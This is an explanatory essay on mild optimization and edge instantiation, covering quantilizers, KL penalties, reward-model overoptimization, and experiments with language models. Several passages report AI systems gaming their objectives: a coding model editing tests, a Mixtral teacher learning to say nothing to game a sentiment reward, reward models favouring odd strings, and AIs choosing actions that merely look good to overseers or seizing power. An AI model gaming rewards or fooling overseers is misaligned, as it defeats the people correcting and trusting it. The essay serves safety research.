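Suppose the trusted distribution picks a disastrous action one time in a million. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% will pick a disastrous action at most one time in 10,000, however highly that action scores. A maximizer will pick it every time if it scores highest. The designers don't have to know which actions are disastrous, only that they are rare. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one.

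The guarantee covers only one choice. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per choice compounds to about 63% over 10,000 independent choices, compared with about 1% for someone who samples directly from the trusted distribution. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer could avoid the compounding by choosing a single plan for the whole period, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations the AI might face, so searching them directly soon becomes impractical.

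The trusted distribution also has to be suitable. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget to penalize some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. If that is wrong, the method can fail completely. Suppose 1% of the actions in the distribution are forms of cheating, and cheating scores highest. The top 1% then consists entirely of cheating. The method also struggles when good solutions are very rare. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, a random choice from the top 1% will almost never find it. A smaller $q$ improves the odds but weakens the guarantee in the same proportion. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble.

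They also doubt that a quantilizer would preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI is more hopeful, because a quantilizer won't delegate to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. This is an advantage over the satisficer, but it again depends on the distribution. People write optimization software all the time, so building an optimizer might not be bizarre under a distribution based on human behaviour.

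### Aiming for a set amount

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, gives an agent an "aspiration" instead of an objective to maximize. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. A satisficer would accept anything above its threshold, including the maximum, but this agent would reject the maximum because it overshoots the target.

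If the agent's model of the world is correct, it can meet any target between the lowest and highest expected totals available to it. The crudest method is to choose at random, with suitable odds, between the plan that minimizes the total and the one that maximizes it. SatisfIA warns that this would be catastrophic. An agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

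Its actual algorithm looks for moderate actions. At each step, it picks one action whose expected result is at or below the target and another whose expected result is at or above it, then randomizes between them so that the overall expected result equals the target. In one of the project's examples, an agent can buy one or two packs of three apples. If its target is five apples, it can buy two packs with probability two-thirds and one pack otherwise. It ends up with three or six apples, but the expected number is five.

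Many different plans usually meet such a target, so the designers can choose among them by other criteria, such as low impact, but they have to choose those criteria carefully. SatisfIA mentions minimizing the variability of the total as a natural idea, but an agent that did this without limit would have the same reason as the cauldron AI to seal the room. The guarantee also holds only if the model of the world is correct. And the project calls for designers to write the decision rule by hand, which excludes systems that consist of a single large neural network.

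### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models already use relatives of the quantilizer. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model produces $N$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This makes any particular answer at most $N$ times as likely as before, so best-of-100 caps the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster at the same one in 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds that the method may be good enough in some cases if developers can choose the best $N$, but is generally far from optimal. The paper proposes sampling from the answers that score above a cutoff, giving more weight to higher scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead deducts points from answers that are unusual for the model, because the reward model may be accurate only on typical ones.

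Developers can also apply the restraint during training. The usual method starts from a base model $\pi_0$ and looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $U$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely a behaviour has become, averaged over the new policy's behaviour.

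Marklund and colleagues prove that restraint of this kind can help. They start from a random choice among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, and penalize the AI for moving away from it. However little information the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and penalty strength gives a better expected result than acting without information. The theorem assumes that some of those starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't show how to find the right combination or guarantee a large improvement.

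A KL penalty is also a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer, because it limits only the average log increase in the actions' probabilities, while a quantilizer limits the increase for each action. Sampling from the top 1% of actions gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats (the natural log of 100) from the base distribution. At the same divergence, a policy could take a disastrous action about 38% of the time even if its base probability were one in a million, and optimization would favor such a policy if the action's proxy score were high enough.

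Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting a policy's KL divergence from a base model can fail badly when the error in the proxy is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare. A policy can then give a small extra probability to outcomes with enormous scores and otherwise behave like the base model. Its average score can be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence is close to zero. Such a policy is no more useful than the base model, though it need not be disastrous. They prove a similar result for a satisficer that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is not heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings no benefit.

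If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true value rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of true value and future reward models could have heavier tails.

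Another weakness is that the base model is only an imitation of the people its designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator must remain uncertain about what those people would do in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take, especially simple ones. An AI could wait for something unprecedented to happen and then switch to a simple, high-scoring policy with little KL divergence from the base model. In their theorem, which concerns an idealized predictor that no computer could run, more training data hardly helps.

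Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. The AI played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. A budget of 10 nats produced a milder version of the same behaviour. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this. If they are right, the AI stayed within its budget relative to the original model but not relative to people.

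One proposal is a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. If these models disagree, the imitator may have to ask a human for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves, but nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator.

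Newer work has found further limits to the KL penalty. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if the base model assigns two images the same probability, the penalty doesn't distinguish between them, so the flawed proxy alone determines which one the trained model favours. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if the base model rarely cheats and the KL divergence stays small.

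*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether a suitable penalty existed in each of four small simulated worlds. It compared a safe policy, one that exploited the proxy, and one trained on the true objective, penalizing each by how much the states it visited differed from those the safe policy visited. With one type of policy, some strength of KL penalty ranked the true-objective policy first in all ten runs in one world, but no strength did so in any run in the other three. A penalty strong enough to rule out exploitation often ruled out real improvement too.

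This trade-off limits the appeal of mild optimization in general. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind argue that weaker optimization restricts all of an AI's planning, good and bad, and they don't expect it to be worth the loss in performance. They see more promise in limiting what the AI optimizes for. The method in *MONA* (2025) trains an AI only on the near-term results of its actions and an overseer's judgement of whether each action is good in the long run. Training then gives the AI no incentive to set up a trick that pays off many steps later, and the DeepMind researchers report that the method can prevent such tricks in language-model agents. The method resembles Christiano's approval agents, and Yudkowsky's reply still applies, since the AI could learn to choose actions that merely look good to the overseer.

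## Do real AI systems drift to extremes?

Evidence of edge instantiation in a real system would have to show that the system's solution is extreme in some respect its objective ignores, and that the result gets worse as optimization gets stronger. Many well-known AI failures don't show this pattern. A program with a bug may do something strange, and a coding model may pass a test by editing the test, but neither failure shows what stronger optimization would do. The best place to look is the reward model, a learned stand-in for human judgement, because researchers can vary how hard they optimize against it.

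### Optimizing against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

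The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gain in gold score closely followed one of two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the early optimization helps and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit declines. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero, meaning no net gain from optimization, at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

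Proxies that were larger or trained on more data were more robust to optimization. A penalty for distance from the base model only worked like stopping training early, since the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it.

If the proxy's errors had been well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. In other experiments they had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would prefer short ones, which is a small case of edge instantiation. But the gold scores show only that the answers got worse, not whether they also got stranger.

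Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This goes against a simple version of the theory, in which a more capable model would exploit a flawed proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warned that models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might not follow their curves.

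### What do reward models like best?

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked directly at the answers that reward models score highest. They gave ten open-source reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes, and each vocabulary held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

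One 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to fairly ordinary words. "LOVE" came first with 4.56, and "wonder" and "HOPE" were close behind. But Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers, starting with a row of x's and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. Putting "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, a common way to mark bold text, raised its score to 9.05. When they dropped the request for one word and asked for the best thing ever, a search produced a string ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.68. One of the top answers for the worst thing ever ended "This famous response WINS!" and didn't name anything bad.

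These strings fit the prediction well. When only single tokens are allowed, the highest-scoring answer is one a person might give, but in a larger solution space it is an odd string that exploits features irrelevant to the question, such as bold type and a confident tone. However, nobody trained a language model on these scores. The search shows that strange high-scoring answers exist, but showing that training would find them requires a separate experiment.

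### Holding a quantity at a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could keep a quantity near a target. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each model ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run. The quantity drifted at random, and at each step the model chose how much to add. The model earned a point for every unit it added, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

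Both models mostly managed this with one quantity. With two, they often did well for dozens of steps, then began to push one far beyond its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with only a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325 units, which earned 325 points, but it lost about 110,000 points because the quantity was so high. The quantity finished 10,978 units above its target of 100.

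In another task, the models split up to ten units per step between two stocks with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to keep the stocks balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept them roughly balanced at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first stock, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. A hint about balance in the instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

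These models only superficially resemble the runaway maximizers of the theory. An optimizer would have stopped, because, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out, the desired behaviour also earned the most reward. The steady increases of five suggest that the model was continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers, which is one of the explanations they propose. Another is that training taught the models to add up separate rewards and increase whichever one is convenient. That would be closer to edge instantiation, but they didn't test it. They also don't report overall failure rates.

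More capable models may do better at this kind of task. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of language-model agents shared a simulated fishery. Groups using GPT-4o mini or various Llama and Qwen models used up the fish within a month or two, often because they took more than 70% in the first harvest. Groups using GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full 12 months. In BioBlue's test of a renewable resource, however, GPT-4o mini tended to harvest too little, so its overfishing probably didn't come from a fixed drive to take as much as possible.

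### Do capable models fail by being incoherent?

Edge instantiation predicts consistent failures, since a maximizer given the same flawed objective will keep finding the same kind of extreme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that capable models are more likely to fail inconsistently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains when one averages over the attempts, like a rifle that always shoots to the left. *Variance* is the scatter between attempts. The measure of interest is the share of error that comes from variance:

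$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

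Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate an optimizer descending toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the correct target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

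Variance's share of the error can rise even as behaviour becomes less erratic overall. A model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 40%. A better model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 67%, even though its answers vary less and its total error is under a third as large.

The tasks also had well-defined correct answers, so they could not show what happens when the objective itself is wrong. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that the bias from a badly specified objective would come to dominate as models improve, because other sources of error shrink. Their results count against the idea that a model trained on a good objective will steadily pursue some other goal. But edge instantiation concerns flawed objectives, and their view of those is close to Yudkowsky's.

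They also argue that a language model is not an optimizer by default, because almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed goal. This is a good reason not to assume that every trained model is a maximizer. But developers don't pick systems at random, and they put great effort into training models to complete long tasks.

### Faces and the most face-like image

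Hibbard thought that a capable machine would learn what people mean by a smile, and image generators seem to support his view. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used them to question how hard it is to teach an AI human values. Nobody can write down exactly what a human face looks like, yet models learn to produce convincing faces without leaving out anything important, so perhaps they could learn values equally well.

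Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, answered that the relevant test is to ask for the most face-like image possible. That could mean taking an image generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and setting the numbers to their most typical values. The result is a normal face. It could also mean searching for the image that a face *detector* scores highest. Programs that altered images in this way, such as DeepDream, produced nightmarish pictures. A generator can therefore model faces very well even when the image a detector scores highest looks nothing like a face.

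The right comparison depends on how an AI would use what it has learned about values. If it produces plans that resemble good human plans, it is like the generator. If it searches for the plan that scores highest, it is like someone looking for the image the detector scores highest, and it needs a scoring rule that remains accurate under that search. Grace's example shows that learning a complicated concept is feasible, which was once much less obvious, but it doesn't show that the learned concept would remain accurate when maximized.

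Many image generators combine the two approaches by using a classifier to steer toward a description while staying close to realistic images. A planner could similarly look for good outcomes among plausible ones. This is a form of mild optimization and, like a quantilizer, it would struggle when good solutions are rare. One critic of Grace's argument predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce a normal face, no matter how good the classifier guiding it was.

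Reward models also provide a more direct test of whether learned values leave things out. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models with rankings from a website where 12,515 users had judged pairs of things, people and concepts. The average correlation was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The users ranked "Universe" first out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" came about 203rd among the users and 6,591st among the models, probably because training data meant to make models harmless often pairs such terms with offensive text. The users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. Still, these reward models had not learned values nearly as well as image generators learn faces.

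### Would an AI look for the flaws in its own values?

Some critics think intuitions from classical optimization are a poor guide to deep learning. A large neural network has billions of parameters that aren't specified in its training objective, yet most of them don't grow to extreme values. Training also doesn't necessarily produce a system whose goal is to do well on that objective. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, but it doesn't try to fill the world with text that is easy to predict.

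The first point is about the wrong variables. Russell's observation concerns features of a solution that compete with what the objective rewards, and a network doesn't generally gain from making a parameter enormous. Networks with moderate parameters can also behave in extreme ways, such as by giving the overlong answers that Gao and colleagues describe. The second point is stronger, because a trained system need not pursue the objective its designers chose, or any objective at all.

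Suppose an AI has learned to value diamonds and recognizes them in ordinary circumstances, but would mistake a certain kind of fake for a real one. Contributors to the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* disagreed about whether it would make fakes. One argued that it would if it chose actions by searching for the plan with the highest predicted value, because an easily made fake that counts as a diamond would score unusually high. Another replied that such an AI has no reason to look for flaws in its own judgement, since its training rewarded thoughts that led to diamonds, such as studying geology. They added that people don't usually plan by looking for whatever would fool them most.

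The reply works for an AI that builds on familiar methods. It is less convincing for one that searches widely for new ways to make diamonds, since it could come across the fake during ordinary engineering without detecting that anything was wrong. Similarly, the search that found the strange strings in the reward models did so without identifying them as flaws.

### Do an AI's motivations have to be exactly right?

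In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of Yudkowsky's premise. He grants that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for a long-term goal that is even slightly wrong, the resulting world will be nearly worthless to people. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. They could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which he thinks leaves much more room for error.

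Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between classifying and maximizing. An image classifier's concept of a cat may differ somewhat from ours and still let it recognize an unusual cat, although the image it scores as most cat-like could be bizarre. Carlsmith thinks that refusing a bad action is more like recognizing the cat. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI could still behave well in every case that matters, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples. Honest people also rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

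The difficulty is in that last step. Suppose an AI is trying to make money and considers a million harmful plans, each more profitable than any harmless one. If its sense of right and wrong rejects 99.99% of them, about 100 get through, and an AI that maximizes profit will choose one of those. The search for profit therefore selects for the rare mistakes in its moral judgment. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, and Carlsmith lists it among the main obstacles to his approach. He argues that making the rule against lying absolute wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI might then become obsessed with reducing any chance that it had lied.

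Part of his answer is to limit the harmful options an AI has, which is more feasible for systems of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence. He also points out that current models follow instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training, and that people who treat the models' failures as evidence should count the successes too. He hopes that models about as reliable as today's could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. But he considers it "extremely dangerous" to depend on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down chances to take power when their motivations are alien.
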